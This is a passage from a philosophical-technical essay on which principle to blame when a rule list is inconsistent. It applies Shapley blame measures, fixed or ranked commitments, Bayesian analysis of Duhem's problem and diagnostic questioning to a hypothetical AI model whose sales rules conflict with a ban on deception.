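*Reasoning under inconsistency* (Konieczny, Lang and Marquis, 2005) offers a way to reason from inconsistent lists that is less sensitive to wording. It treats the comma between the sentences on a list as a connective weaker than "and". A list joined by commas holds in a situation if no other situation satisfies all the same sentences and at least one more. In the honesty example, the list holds if the assistant tells none of the three lies or all of them. It doesn't hold if the assistant tells only the lie about stock, because that satisfies R1, but telling the other two lies as well would satisfy R1, R2 and R3.

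Merging the R rules or paraphrasing R1 does not change this result, but splitting H into three separate bans does. Every combination of lies and honest answers then satisfies exactly three of the six rules. No combination satisfies the same three rules as another plus a fourth, so the list holds whatever the assistant says. This logic therefore removes some of the effects of wording, but it does not settle the choice between honesty and the lies under any of these wordings.

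Another response is to set a standard for dividing principles, such as counting rules with the same justification as one. If R1, R2 and R3 all rest on the aim of increasing sales, they would become one principle and tie with H. This may be a sensible way to organize a list, but we would have to examine the reasons behind the rules to see which share a justification before calculating any blame.

### What the pattern does establish

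A self-contradictory principle is certainly defective. Nobody can obey "greet the user and do not greet the user" in any situation, so someone must reword or delete it, or correct the translation if the original rule was sensible. A principle that the facts make impossible to follow may not be defective. Nobody can obey "answer every message before noon" when a message arrives at one o'clock, but the rule may only need an exception.

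For other principles, we need an assumption that connects conflicts to defects. Suppose that sound principles never conflict, which some philosophers deny. Then every minimal conflict contains at least one defective principle, so if exactly one principle on the list is defective, it must belong to every minimal conflict.

A reviewer who knew that each assistant had exactly one bad rule could therefore identify U as the bad rule in the twin. The same reasoning would point to H in the honesty example, but three rules are bad there, so the assumption of a single defect is false, and the pattern would not reveal this. Even when only one rule is defective, the pattern may not identify it. The three rules about the side-effects leaflet have only one conflict, which involves all of them, so any of the three could be the defective one.

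Even if we don't assume a single defect, the defective principles form a hitting set, a set with at least one member in every minimal conflict. In the honesty example, either H is defective or R1, R2 and R3 all are. This leaves nine of the sixteen possible sets of defective principles and excludes the set containing only R1.

The number of defects is also at least the size of the smallest repair. If the list contains the two contradictory language rules and the three leaflet rules, there must be at least two defects, one in each group. There can be more defects than this minimum, as in the honesty example, where three rules are defective but the smallest repair contains only one rule.

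We can restore consistency without removing any free principle, but a free principle may still be wrong. De Bona and Hunter imagine police investigating a jewelry shop robbery. The salesperson says, "I did not open the safe, and the robbers had no guns." The security chief says that only the manager or the salesperson could have opened the safe, and that the robbers had guns. The manager says, "I did not open the safe."

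The only minimal conflict is between the salesperson and the security chief, who disagree about the guns. The manager's statement is free, so the police might ignore it. But if the salesperson admits that the robbers may have had guns and withdraws that part of the statement, the three remaining statements still cannot all be true, because someone did open the safe. The manager may be the one who is lying. The conflict about the guns had hidden a second conflict about the safe.

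As with the chat-logging rules, weakening one sentence has put a free sentence in a new conflict. Leaving free principles alone is therefore safe only if the repair removes whole sentences.

A change in the facts can have the same effect. In another of De Bona and Hunter's examples, three companies merge and combine their rules about the board of directors. One rule bars the chief executive from the board, another requires the chief financial officer to be on it, and a conditional rule requires the chief executive to be on the board if the financial officer is. At first Jane holds both jobs. The conditional rule then means only that if Jane is on the board, Jane is on the board, so it is free, and the conflict is between the other two. Once a different person becomes chief executive, all three rules form a minimal conflict. The wording of the conditional rule is the same, and any fault in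 it was already there when Jane held both jobs.

### Are the fewest changes the likeliest repair?

Someone could accept the proof and still defend removing H, because removing it takes one change, while keeping it means deleting three rules. They could argue that if we know nothing else, we should guess that the smaller repair is correct, since one mistake is more likely than three. This reasoning gives the right answer in the twin example.

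But this bet, like Reiter's preference for single-fault diagnoses, assumes that faults are rare and independent. If one manager wrote all three R rules to increase sales, discovering that one is bad makes the other two more suspect. The assumption may be reasonable for a particular list, but it needs evidence about how that list came about.

The size of a repair also depends on how the rules are worded. Once the company merges the three R rules into one, removing either H or the merged rule takes one change. But merging the rules should not make H any more likely to be sound.

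Another defense of small repairs is that they preserve as much as possible, whatever the likely cause of the conflict. This avoids any claim about probability, but the number of sentences is a poor measure of what a repair preserves. H is one sentence, yet it applies to every conversation in which the assistant could deceive someone, while the three R rules cover only stock levels, whether the assistant is human, and side effects.

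Programming offers some evidence about how well small repairs locate mistakes. In many languages, a compiler checks that the parts of a program use compatible types of data, such as numbers and lists. In *Learning to Blame*, Seidel, Sibghat and colleagues (2017) discuss a student's program for adding up the numbers in a list. The program should return 0 for an empty list, but the student's version returns an empty list. Elsewhere, the program uses "+" to add its own result to a number, which fails if the result is a list.

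Changing the empty list to 0 makes the types compatible, and so does changing "+" to an operator that joins lists. Each repair takes one change, so a tool that looks for the smallest repair has to report both places or choose one arbitrarily. Designers can weight kinds of change differently, but Seidel and colleagues object that these weights reflect the designers' own ideas about which errors are likely.

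They instead trained a model on records of students' mistakes and fixes. In tests on more than 5,000 faulty programs from two runs of a course, the model's first guess matched the part that the student later changed 72% of the time, 16 percentage points better than the best existing tool and 28 points better than the compiler. The logical structure of the error still helped narrow the search. A change outside the smallest group of expressions needed to produce the error cannot fix it, and discarding everything outside that group made the model more accurate. The records of past mistakes helped the model choose among the remaining expressions.

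The equivalent for value principles would be a record of past conflicts and the rules that people changed to resolve them. It would need careful interpretation. Seidel and colleagues treated the first later version that the compiler accepted as the student's fix. This is a reasonable guide to the mistake, because the student usually knows what the program is meant to do. But a company's record would show which rules it had given up, whether or not it should have. If the company had usually sacrificed honesty to increase sales, a model trained on that record would select H for removal.

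## What changes when some commitments are fixed or ranked?

We cannot tell from the conflicts alone whether H, the ban on deception, or U, the ban on upsetting people, is at fault, so we need another basis for choosing between them. One possible basis is a decision about which commitments are open to revision. The honesty example has relied on such a decision from the start, because it left the facts off the list and so treated them as fixed.

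### Putting the facts on the list

Suppose we add F1 (the warehouse is full), F2 (the assistant is a computer program) and F3 (the treatment makes some patients sick). H now reads "do not tell users anything false that they would believe", so it forbids the claim about stock only when combined with F1. The minimal conflicts become {H,R1,F1}, {H,R2,F2} and {H,R3,F3}.

H gets 1/3 from each conflict, so its Shapley share of the conflict count is 1, and every other member gets 1/3. The fact that the warehouse is full therefore gets as much blame as the instruction to lie about it. There are also nine minimal repairs instead of two, because we can remove either H alone or one other member, the rule or the fact, from each conflict. One of the nine keeps all four rules and removes all three facts.

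*Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (Corea and Thimm, 2019) deals with the same problem in the rules that companies use to make decisions about customers. Several people usually write these rules bit by bit, and a case study at a large insurer found errors in 27% of the rules it examined. Deleting a fact from a customer's file would not change the customer, so Corea and Thimm treat facts as indisputable and look for faults only in the rules.

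They propose new conditions for measures of this kind:

- Rule consistency: the total is 0 exactly when the rules are compatible with every consistent selection of the facts.
- Fact elision: adding a fact that no rule contradicts leaves the total unchanged.
- Rule emphasis, which is optional: adding a rule that takes part in a conflict raises the total more than adding its conclusion as a fact.
- Fact-minimality: no fact gets any blame.

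Rule consistency is incompatible with the usual requirement that only consistent lists score 0. A file containing the facts a and not-a is inconsistent, but its total is 0 because no rule is involved.

The adjusted Shapley value takes the blame off the facts in four steps:

1. For every group of members, work out what each one adds to the group's inconsistency, with Shapley's usual weights.
2. Add up the amounts that belong to facts.
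3. Divide that sum equally among the rules in the group that belong to some conflict there.
4. Total each rule's amounts over all the groups.

Consider the bases {a, "a implies b", not-b} and {a, "a implies b", "a implies not-b"}. Each is a single minimal conflict with three members, so the ordinary Shapley value of every member is 1/3. If facts can't be blamed, their shares go to the rules. In the first base, a and not-b are facts, so the only rule gets 1. In the second, only a is a fact, so the two rules get 1/2 each. The two bases have the same pattern of conflicts, so this difference comes only from the labels "fact" and "rule".

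### What the adjusted value can and cannot find

One of Corea and Thimm's examples has three facts about a person: they are a customer, they are a platinum customer, and they have a mental condition. Under the first rule, customers can enter contracts. Under the second, people with a mental condition cannot, and under the third, they are not platinum customers. There are two minimal conflicts. One contains the first two rules and the facts that the person is a customer and has a mental condition. The other contains the third rule and the facts that the person has a mental condition and is a platinum customer.

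The ordinary Shapley value assigns the most blame, 7/12, to the fact that the customer has a mental condition, which nobody can act on. The adjusted value assigns 5/9 to each of the first two rules and 8/9 to the third, which is the only rule in its conflict. This is more useful to a company deciding which rule to look at first. However, the harmless first rule, which says customers can sign contracts, gets the same score as the second, which bars anyone with a mental condition from contracts and is the one many people would object to most.

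The scores of 5/9 and 8/9 are also slightly odd, because the first two rules are assigned some blame from a conflict they have no part in. The adjusted value pools the facts' blame across all the conflicts in a group before dividing it. If each conflict instead had a total of 1, shared only among its own rules, the scores would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1. In the honesty example, the same pooling gives H about 1.34 and each R rule about 0.55, compared with 3/2 and 1/2 when the facts are left off the list.

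Applying this method to principles raises two further problems. One is that Corea and Thimm's notation treats any statement without an "if" as a fact, including both "say that stock is low" and "do not say that stock is low". If the company writes all the R rules this way and splits H into its three bans, all six count as facts and the list scores 0. A principle's grammar should not exempt it from scrutiny, so someone has to decide on other grounds what counts as a fact.

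The other problem arises when the facts include a violation, which the honesty example rules out. Suppose someone promised to pay but didn't, and the principle is "if you promised to pay, pay". Together, the facts and the principle have the form {a, "a implies b", not-b}, so the principle gets all the blame because somebody broke it.

### Adding up over many cases

A company may apply the same rules to thousands of customers a day. In *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases*, Corea, Thimm and Delfmann (2021) add up each rule's adjusted score over all these cases. In their example, a rule that takes part in conflicts in all four cases has the highest total, 2, and they recommend revising it first. They also tested the approach on rules extracted from records of real business processes. In a loan process, all 31,509 cases were inconsistent, and many rules ranked high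 in some cases and low in others. They see this variation as a reason to look at all the cases together.

If we treat the assistant's three conversations as separate cases, each contains one conflict, in which H and one R rule tie at 1/2 each. H ranks worst overall, with a total of 3/2 against 1/2 for each R rule, because it applies in all three conversations. A general principle will tend to do badly on this kind of count, since it has more chances to conflict with something.

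Whether to trust facts over rules depends on the setting. Parisi and Grant, in *On Measuring Inconsistency in Relational Databases with Denial Constraints*, tailor their measures to databases, where errors are generally in the data rather than the constraints. (A denial constraint forbids certain combinations of entries.) Given {a, "a implies b", not-b}, a business analyst would suspect the rule, while a database manager would suspect one of the entries, a or not-b. Both rely on experience of where errors usually arise, not on the conflict itself.

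### Fixing a principle

We can fix principles in the same way as facts. The simplest method, which *Shapley Revisited* describes for databases, is to treat some principles as always present and divide responsibility only among the rest. A minimal conflict is then a smallest group of revisable principles that cannot all hold alongside the fixed commitments.

If we fix H, then R1, R2 and R3 are each inconsistent with it, so each is a minimal conflict by itself and scores 1. If we fix the three R rules instead, the only minimal conflict is {H}, and H scores 1. The table compares this method with the adjusted Shapley value, which keeps the fixed members on the list and moves their blame onto the others.

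| Fixed commitments | H, always-present method | Each R rule, always-present method | H, adjusted value | Each R rule, adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three facts | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| The facts and H | Fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The facts and the R rules | 1 | Fixed | 3 | 0 |

When the R rules are fixed, the two methods assign H different amounts of blame. One counts the single principle that must be given up, while the other keeps the original total of three conflicts. Both place the blame on H only because we fixed the R rules.

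Fixing a single rule can be enough to put all the blame on H. Suppose the company fixes only R1, the rule about stock. H cannot hold alongside R1, so {H} is a minimal conflict. {H,R2} and {H,R3} are then no longer minimal, because H is already a conflict by itself. The always-present method therefore gives H a score of 1 and makes R2 and R3 free. Fixing the stock rule has also cleared the rules about being human and about side effects, although nobody has defended either.

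If the company fixes too much, such as both H and R1, no change to the other rules can restore consistency. A measure that ignores conflicts among fixed commitments, as rule consistency requires for conflicts among facts, would not reveal this. It is therefore worth checking that the fixed commitments are compatible before scoring anything else.

### Ranking instead of fixing

Ranking commitments is less drastic than fixing them, because even an important principle can still carry some blame. *Measuring the blame of each formula for inconsistent prioritized knowledge bases* (Mu, Liu and Jin, 2012) proposes a family of blame measures, guided by a principle of proportionality, that use both the minimal conflicts and the priority level of each member.

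A simpler scheme, not one of theirs, shows how much the scores depend on the strength of the ranking. Each conflict has a total blame of 1, split between its two members. When the members have different ranks, the lower one gets k times as much blame as the higher one. If H ranks above the R rules, H scores 3/(1+k) and each R rule scores k/(1+k).

| k | H | Each R rule | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
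| 1 (rank ignored) | 3/2 | 1/2 | H |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | H |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | Neither |
| 5 | 1/2 | 5/6 | R rules |

H avoids the worst score only if k is greater than 3, the number of rules H conflicts with. If the sales department wrote seven more rules of the same kind, k would have to be greater than 10. So a company can rank honesty first and honesty can still get the worst blame score, because many rules conflict with it.

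As k grows, H's score approaches 0 and each R rule's approaches 1, the same result as fixing H. Fixing H is a hard constraint on revision, which rules out removing a principle, while a soft constraint only counts against removing it. Kedian Mu considered lists with both kinds of constraint in 2018. Under a hard constraint, extra sales rules make no difference to H, but conflict can never count against H, even if it turns out to be badly worded.

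In software engineering, *A Blame-Based Approach to Generating Proposals for Handling Inconsistency in Software Requirements* (Mu, Liu and Jin, 2012) weighs each requirement's blame against its value to the specification, then uses the result to propose combinations of requirements whose revision would eliminate every minimal conflict. Considering value as well as blame seems right, but it is easier to assign values to requirements than to moral principles, since a client who pays for the software has some authority over what it should do. If a reviewer divides blame by value, H comes out better than the R rules only if its value is more than three times theirs, and the reviewer would need a basis for assigning those values.

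### Can blame scores supply the missing ranking?

Contraction can use blame scores to select which sentences to remove. Hunter and Konieczny propose also using the scores to rank sentences for any reasoning method that requires a priority order when none has been given. The sentences with the lowest Shapley values get the highest priority.

*A reasoning platform based on the MI Shapley inconsistency value* (Konieczny and Roussel, 2013) describes software that uses this value to rank sentences. In its example, six sentences assert a, each with some further claim, and a seventh, "not-a and not-b", conflicts with each of them. The seventh scores 3 and ranks last, while "a and b" scores 1/2 and ranks first.

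One method of reasoning goes down the ranking level by level and skips any level that conflicts with what it has already accepted. It keeps three sentences:

- "a and b"
- "a and not-c and f"
- "a, and if not-c then not-e"

From these it derives both a and "not-c and not-e". Neither follows under the cautious methods that use no ranking, because one maximal consistent subset contains only the seventh sentence.

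The ranking produces more conclusions, but it adds no information, because anyone could have worked out the ranking from the list of minimal conflicts. In this example it works much like a vote on a, in which six sentences outnumber one. The vote is decent evidence if the seven sentences come from independent witnesses, but much weaker evidence if one person wrote the six that agree.

The same scores can even lead to different conclusions. Konieczny and Roussel also describe a negotiation procedure that drops the sentences with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the remaining sentences are consistent. It drops the seventh sentence first, then "a and not-c and e". Three sentences then tie for the highest score, and the procedure drops them all, including "a and not-c and f", which ranked second best at the start. Without that sentence, "not-c and not-e" no longer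 follows.

In the honesty example, if we go down the derived ranking, we accept all three instructions to deceive people and then skip H, so the ranking fails in the same case as the blame scores.

Treating a ranking derived from blame scores as independent evidence would make the problem worse, because it counts the same conflicts twice. Suppose a reviewer ranks the R rules above H because of their blame scores, then applies the earlier scheme for ranked lists with k equal to 3. H now takes 3/4 of the blame in each of the three conflicts. Its score rises from 3/2 to 9/4, and each R rule's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The case against H looks stronger, although the reviewer has found no new conflicts.

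Some theories of belief revision need a number for how firmly an agent believes each new piece of information, and any particular number is hard to justify. Hunter and Konieczny suggest computing it from the information itself and the agent's policy on contradictions, which they think avoids the problem. But this seems to move the problem to the policy, which needs its own justification.

### When is it fair to fix something?

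There is a good case for fixing a commitment when its support does not depend on the dispute. Anyone can count the boxes in the warehouse and get the same result whichever rule they prefer, so fixing F1 narrows the search without favoring any rule. A company can also treat a law as fixed, because it has to obey the law. But then the method finds only what the company must change, and the law itself could still be at fault.

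Fixing H to decide between H and the R rules, however, assumes the answer. A defender of H could reply that the ban on deception is better supported than a rule about sales, which is true in this example. But then that support is the whole reason for favoring H, and the score of 1 for each R rule only reflects it. Entrenchment, the ranking that guides contraction, needs the same kind of outside support.

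A less circular approach is to fix a commitment that is not in dispute, much as moral philosophers treat some considered judgements as provisional fixed points. Let G be "patients should have accurate information about their own health and treatment". Many people who disagree about sales tactics could accept G.

In the honesty example, G rules out telling a patient that the treatment has no side effects. R3 becomes a minimal conflict by itself, so it scores 1 and every repair must now remove it. The conflicts {H,R1} and {H,R2} remain, so H's score falls from 3/2 to 1, and R1 and R2 stay at 1/2. In the twin example, G requires the assistant to give the patient the test result, which U forbids. U becomes a minimal conflict by itself and scores 1, and the three sound T rules become free.

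Fixing G identifies a bad rule in each list without blaming a sound one, and it doesn't require fixing H or U. No measure could do this from the pattern of conflicts alone. But G is about patients, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant may lie about stock or about being human, and the smallest repair still removes H along with R3. To clear H completely, the company would have to fix two more commitments, such as "shoppers should know what they are buying into" and "people should know when they are talking to a machine". Each R rule would then score 1.

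A sales manager could answer by fixing "use whatever wording sells the most". If lying about stock sells more, H is inconsistent with that commitment and scores 1. The arithmetic is as sound as it was for G. To reject the manager's commitment, the company would have to argue that sales do not justify misleading people. To keep G, it would have to defend what G protects, such as a patient's chance to refuse a treatment because of its side effects.

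## Can probabilities and further tests find the defective principle?

Fixing a commitment treats it as certain. A reviewer who is only fairly confident in H, the ban on deception, could instead give every principle a probability of being defective and revise those probabilities after finding that the principles conflict. Philosophers of science have worked out this approach for a similar problem, finding which part of a theory is at fault when a prediction fails.

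### Duhem's problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict where a planet will be tonight, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, and assumptions about their telescope. If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of these is wrong, but the observation does not show which. Philosophers call the extra assumptions auxiliary hypotheses.

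Gershman (2019) points out that blaming an auxiliary hypothesis can lead to discoveries, even though it can look like an excuse. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet, which led them to Neptune.

The same difficulty arises in software that AI agents keep modifying, the subject of *OOM-RL II* (2026). If such a system loses money, the loss is evidence about the outcome, but it does not imply that the software or the model is defective.

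### A calculation about the moon

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief. After an observation, they multiply each possibility's initial probability, called its prior, by how likely that possibility made the observation, then rescale the results to add up to 1. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) restates and extends a 1979 application of this method.

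Over the centuries, the moon appears to speed up slightly in its orbit. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the observed rate, and astronomers counted this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched. Astronomers kept Newton's theory anyway. They blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter. (If the earth turns more slowly, days get longer and the moon seems to move faster.)

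Dorling gives the theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.6, and treats the two as independent.

| Theory | Auxiliary | Prior | Relative chance of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The 1/50 is Dorling's estimate that astronomers gave only about 2% of their belief in rival theories to ones that could explain the speeding up without appealing to the earth's rotation. The products add up to 0.4012. The theory's new probability is 0.36/0.4012, or about 0.897, which is almost unchanged. The auxiliary's new probability is 0.0012/0.4012, or about 0.003.

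The auxiliary can lose more probability than the theory even when it starts out more probable. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07. This result depends mostly on the 1/50. If every rival theory had predicted the observation, that figure would be 1, and the same starting probabilities would lead to 0.13 for the theory and 0.78 for the auxiliary. Dorling thinks this is the usual situation in the social sciences. For example, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, while rival theories could easily explain why they rose.

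In 2001 Michael Strevens isolated the part of the change that comes from learning only that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. If the two are independent, learning this multiplies the odds on each by the probability that the other is false, so the theory's odds fall further when the auxiliary is more probable. With Dorling's original priors, the odds on the theory fall from 9:1 to 3.6:1, a probability of 0.78, and the auxiliary's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.13.

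The main objection is that the verdict depends on the choice of priors. Hartmann (2024) recalls that the philosopher Deborah Mayo called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem". Anyone who knows which hypothesis the scientists blamed can look for numbers that produce that answer, and other numbers would produce a different one.

Dorling replies that the result is robust. Even if the auxiliary starts at 0.99, it ends at 0.165, while the theory falls only to 0.75. This is a good answer in the moon case, but it relies on the figure of 1/50, which is also an estimate of what astronomers believed. The objection is right that we can't use the calculation to choose our starting beliefs, but we can still use it to find out which of them the verdict depends on.

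### The same calculation for the assistant's rules

If we again assume that sound principles never conflict, the conflicts in the honesty example imply only that either H is defective or R1, R2 and R3 all are. Strevens's version of the calculation therefore applies. If H's soundness is independent of the soundness of the R rules, the odds that H is sound are multiplied by the probability that all three R rules are defective.

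| Starting assumptions | Probability that all three R rules are defective | H defective, after | Each R rule defective, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every rule, independently | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 for H, 0.5 for each R rule, independently | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 for H, 0.1 for the R rules, which stand or fall together | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the top row, the odds that H, the ban on deception, is sound fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 1,000. A reviewer who starts with the same opinion of every rule therefore becomes almost certain that H is the bad one. In the middle row, the reviewer starts with a high opinion of H and a low opinion of the sales rules, and the conflicts mostly confirm the low opinion of the sales rules. The bottom row covers three rules written by one author, who either understood the job or did not.

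These priors must be opinions the reviewer held before noticing the conflicts. Otherwise the reviewer counts the same conflicts twice, as happens when a ranking is based on blame scores.

Applied to the twin example, the top row gives the right answer, that U, the ban on upsetting people, is almost certainly defective. This method can be right about both lists, unlike a measure based on the pattern of conflicts, because a reviewer can start with different probabilities for H and U. But the difference between those probabilities comes from what the reviewer already thinks about deception and distress.

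### When many conflicts are evidence of a defect

If each rule that conflicts with H has a 0.1 probability of being defective, independently of the others, each new conflict divides the odds that H is sound by ten. If that probability is 0.5, each new conflict halves the odds. Even at 0.5, a reviewer who starts with a 0.01 probability that H is defective should think it more likely defective than not after seven conflicts.

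But if the R rules are either all sound or all defective, the odds fall only once, however many rules there are. A paraphrase of R1 is defective exactly when R1 is, so adding one leaves the odds unchanged as long as the reviewer recognizes it as a paraphrase. It still raises H's blame score on measures that count conflicts.

Even a small chance of a common fault makes a large difference. Suppose the R rules are independent as in the top row, except that there is a 2% chance that their author was careless throughout and all three are bad. The probability that H is defective then falls from 0.99 to 0.84.

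So frequent conflict is good evidence against a principle when the principles it conflicts with are each well supported and the reasons for trusting them are separate. The principles that conflict with U meet both conditions. People have different reasons for giving patients their results, warning hikers about floods and correcting a dangerous dosage, and it would be a strange coincidence if all three were wrong. But the principles that conflict with H could all be wrong for the same reason, because somebody wanted to increase sales.

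The figures also depend on the assumption that sound principles never conflict. Suppose instead that conflicts like these can arise when there are too few defective principles to explain them, but are then only a twentieth as likely as when there are enough. If each rule has a prior probability of 0.1 of being defective, the probability that H is defective becomes 0.69, and the probability that none of the four rules is defective becomes 0.22.

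### Choosing the next test

When several components could be at fault, an engineer takes another measurement. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that chooses which measurement to take. The program uses the probability that each component fails, which might come from the manufacturer, and assumes that components fail independently. De Kleer and Williams say the method could also handle dependent faults, but only with a great deal of data.

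One of their circuits has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each of which should output 6. The adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and the adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. A2 outputs 12, but A1 outputs 10. If each component has a 0.01 chance of being broken, the two most likely explanations are that only A1 is broken and that only M1 is broken, each with a probability of 0.478.

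The program measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities:

$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th explanation. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the entropy that would remain after each result, averages these values, weighted by the probability of each result, and picks the measurement with the lowest average.

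Here it picks the output of M1, which should be wrong if M1 is broken and 6 if A1 is broken. Measuring M3 would reveal very little, because its output should be 6 under both leading explanations.

M1's output is 6, which raises the probability that only A1 is broken to 0.942. de Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when an explanation reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. Stopping here would be a mistake, because two more measurements show that M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 6, so M2 must be broken. The explanation that only M2 and A2 are broken now has a probability of 0.970, and it is correct. A1 had correctly added 6 and 4, while A2's sum was 2 too high, which masked the fault in M2. When a fault in A1 alone was the most probable explanation, the true explanation had a probability of less than 0.01.

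### One question about the sales rules

We can choose a question about the assistant's rules in the same way. If the R rules are either all defective or all sound, there are three possibilities: only H is defective (probability 0.474), only the R rules are (0.474), or all four rules are (0.053). The entropy of this distribution is about 1.25 bits.

Suppose we can find out for certain whether R1, the rule about stock, is sound. If it is, R2 and R3 are sound too, so H must be defective. If R1 is defective, so are R2 and R3. That fully explains the conflicts, so the probability that H is defective returns to its starting value of 0.1. On average, the answer leaves about 0.25 bits of entropy. It removes almost one bit, and a yes-or-no answer can't remove more than one. Asking about H would be equally informative, but asking about R2 after R1 would add no information.

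If the rules are independent and each has a 0.1 chance of being defective, more tests are needed. Suppose a reliable tester finds that R1 is defective, then R2, then R3. The probability that H is defective falls from 0.99 to 0.92, then 0.53, then 0.1. Further tests can therefore correct a badly chosen starting point, but a reviewer who stops at a threshold of 0.9 would delete H before running any.

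### Debuggers that ask questions

Researchers have tested this approach on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. In *Interactive ontology debugging*, Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues (2011) found 1,782 possible minimal repairs for a single ontology about transportation.

Their program does not ask an expert which statement is wrong. It finds a consequence that some repairs would preserve and others would rule out, then asks whether the corrected ontology should have that consequence. The three rules about the side-effects leaflet show how this works. Their Shapley values are equal, but if only one of them is defective, two questions are enough to find it:

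1. Should the reply name all twenty side effects? If not, the rule that requires this is defective.
2. If it should, should the reply also stay under a hundred words? If so, the defective rule is the one that demands a full-sentence explanation of each effect. If not, it is the word limit.

A simple strategy is to choose questions that rule out about half of the remaining repairs whatever the answer. With 1,782 repairs, perfect halving would take about eleven questions. The entropy method also uses the probability of each repair, and in some tests it needed up to 60% fewer questions than halving.

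Bad starting probabilities made the search longer. For an economics ontology, the entropy method needed 3.2 questions on average when confident priors favored the true repair, and 12.3 when equally confident priors disfavored it. In searches of only a few questions, bad priors could make the entropy method need about one more question than halving. In longer searches, the entropy method tended to make up the difference because each answer corrected the probabilities.

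Shchekotykhin and colleagues set the priors by estimating how often users misuse words such as "not" and "some", so a statement with more of these words got a higher probability of being wrong. In one example, a statement has a 0.05 chance of error for each of two uses of "some", 0.01 for "not", and 0.001 for each of two simpler elements, which gives a combined chance of 0.108. This is a sensible way to look for slips in writing, but it would not reveal that R3, a short and clear rule, should not exist.

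The number of statements each question covers also matters. *On Expert Behaviors and Question Types for Efficient Query-Based Ontology Fault Localization* (Rodler, 2020) compared questions about a group of statements with questions about one statement at a time. Single-statement questions required less work from the expert in 66% of cases and always cut the wait for the next question by at least 80%.

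Experts can also answer incorrectly. Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019), in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, had 23 students debug one ontology by answering a program's questions and another by writing their own test cases. Answering questions took 24.9 minutes on average and writing test cases took 34.0, but the students found about the same share of the faults either way (91% and 89%). About a quarter of the students made at least one mistake.

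In an earlier study by the same group, only 10 of 29 students found all the faults, although the students' average confidence was 83%. Those who failed were slightly more confident than those who succeeded. Most students didn't recognize the correct diagnosis even when the program displayed it. They were wrong in 24% of the test cases about what should not follow from the ontology, compared with 10% of those about what should.

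### What counts as a test of a value principle?

The students had a written description of what the ontology was supposed to contain, so their answers could be checked. *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis* (2023) states explicitly that diagnosing a computer program also has to start from a specification of the intended results, with an "oracle", usually the user, answering questions about them. For a company's rules, the managers can be the oracle if the question is what the company intended. They may well have intended the assistant to lie about stock, in which case R1 passes the test. Whether the company ought to have intended this is a separate question that can't be settled by consulting a document.

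Someone repairing a circuit presumes that the design is correct and the device is at fault. De Kleer and Williams note that someone building a theory presumes instead that the world is correct and the theory has to change. Neither presumption applies when a principle clashes with someone's verdict on a case, because either the principle or the verdict could be wrong.

Some tests are still possible, such as checking a factual claim that a principle relies on. If R3 rested mainly on the claim that patients recover better when nobody mentions side effects, researchers could study whether they do. If they don't, R3 loses its main support. Even if they do, R3 might be wrong, because patients may have a right to know about side effects.

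Another is to investigate where the rules came from. A memo that ordered the adoption of all three R rules to increase sales would show that the rules are not independent, though not that any of them is bad. The calculation would then move from the top row of the table toward the bottom one.

Judging a particular case is the closest equivalent to Reiter's engineer measuring a gate. A reviewer could ask whether the assistant should tell this patient, who is deciding whether to drive home, that the treatment has no side effects. If the answer is no, R3 is at least too broad. That answer does not settle whether R3 needs an exception or should be dropped. It also does not show that H is correct, since H might still be wrong about surprise parties. Circuit tests have the same limitation, because a broken component can give the right output for some inputs.

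### When the tester has already taken sides

Suppose a tester who judges R1 is right 80% of the time, whether R1 is sound or defective. In the case where the R rules are either all sound or all defective, a verdict that R1 is sound raises the probability that H is defective from 0.53 to 0.80, compared with 1 if the tester were always right. A verdict that R1 is defective lowers it to 0.27, compared with 0.1. The test is less informative than one by an infallible tester but still worth doing, and more testers would help if their mistakes were independent.

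If the tester instead reaches the verdict by applying H, the verdict provides no evidence about whether H is defective. Such a tester reasons that R1 requires deception, that deception is always wrong, and that R1 is therefore defective. The tester would have given this verdict whether or not H was sound, so the probability that H is defective should stay at 0.53. A reviewer who mistook the verdict for a reliable, independent test would lower the figure to 0.1. A sales manager who approves R1 because it increases sales provides no evidence either, since the manager would approve it whether or not H was sound. Asking ten people who learned the same rule from the same training manual would not help, since they would all give the same answer.

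A tester therefore needs some basis for judging the case other than the principles in dispute. For example, a shopper might rush to buy a coat because a sales assistant said stock was low, and then see a full warehouse. The shopper can explain what was bad about this without citing a rule against deception. They might have wanted more time to compare prices, or might not have been able to afford the coat that month. These complaints are evidence against R1 even for someone undecided about H. A defender of the sales rules could still reply that the shopper's regret matters less than the sale.

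## How do philosophers decide which principle to reject?

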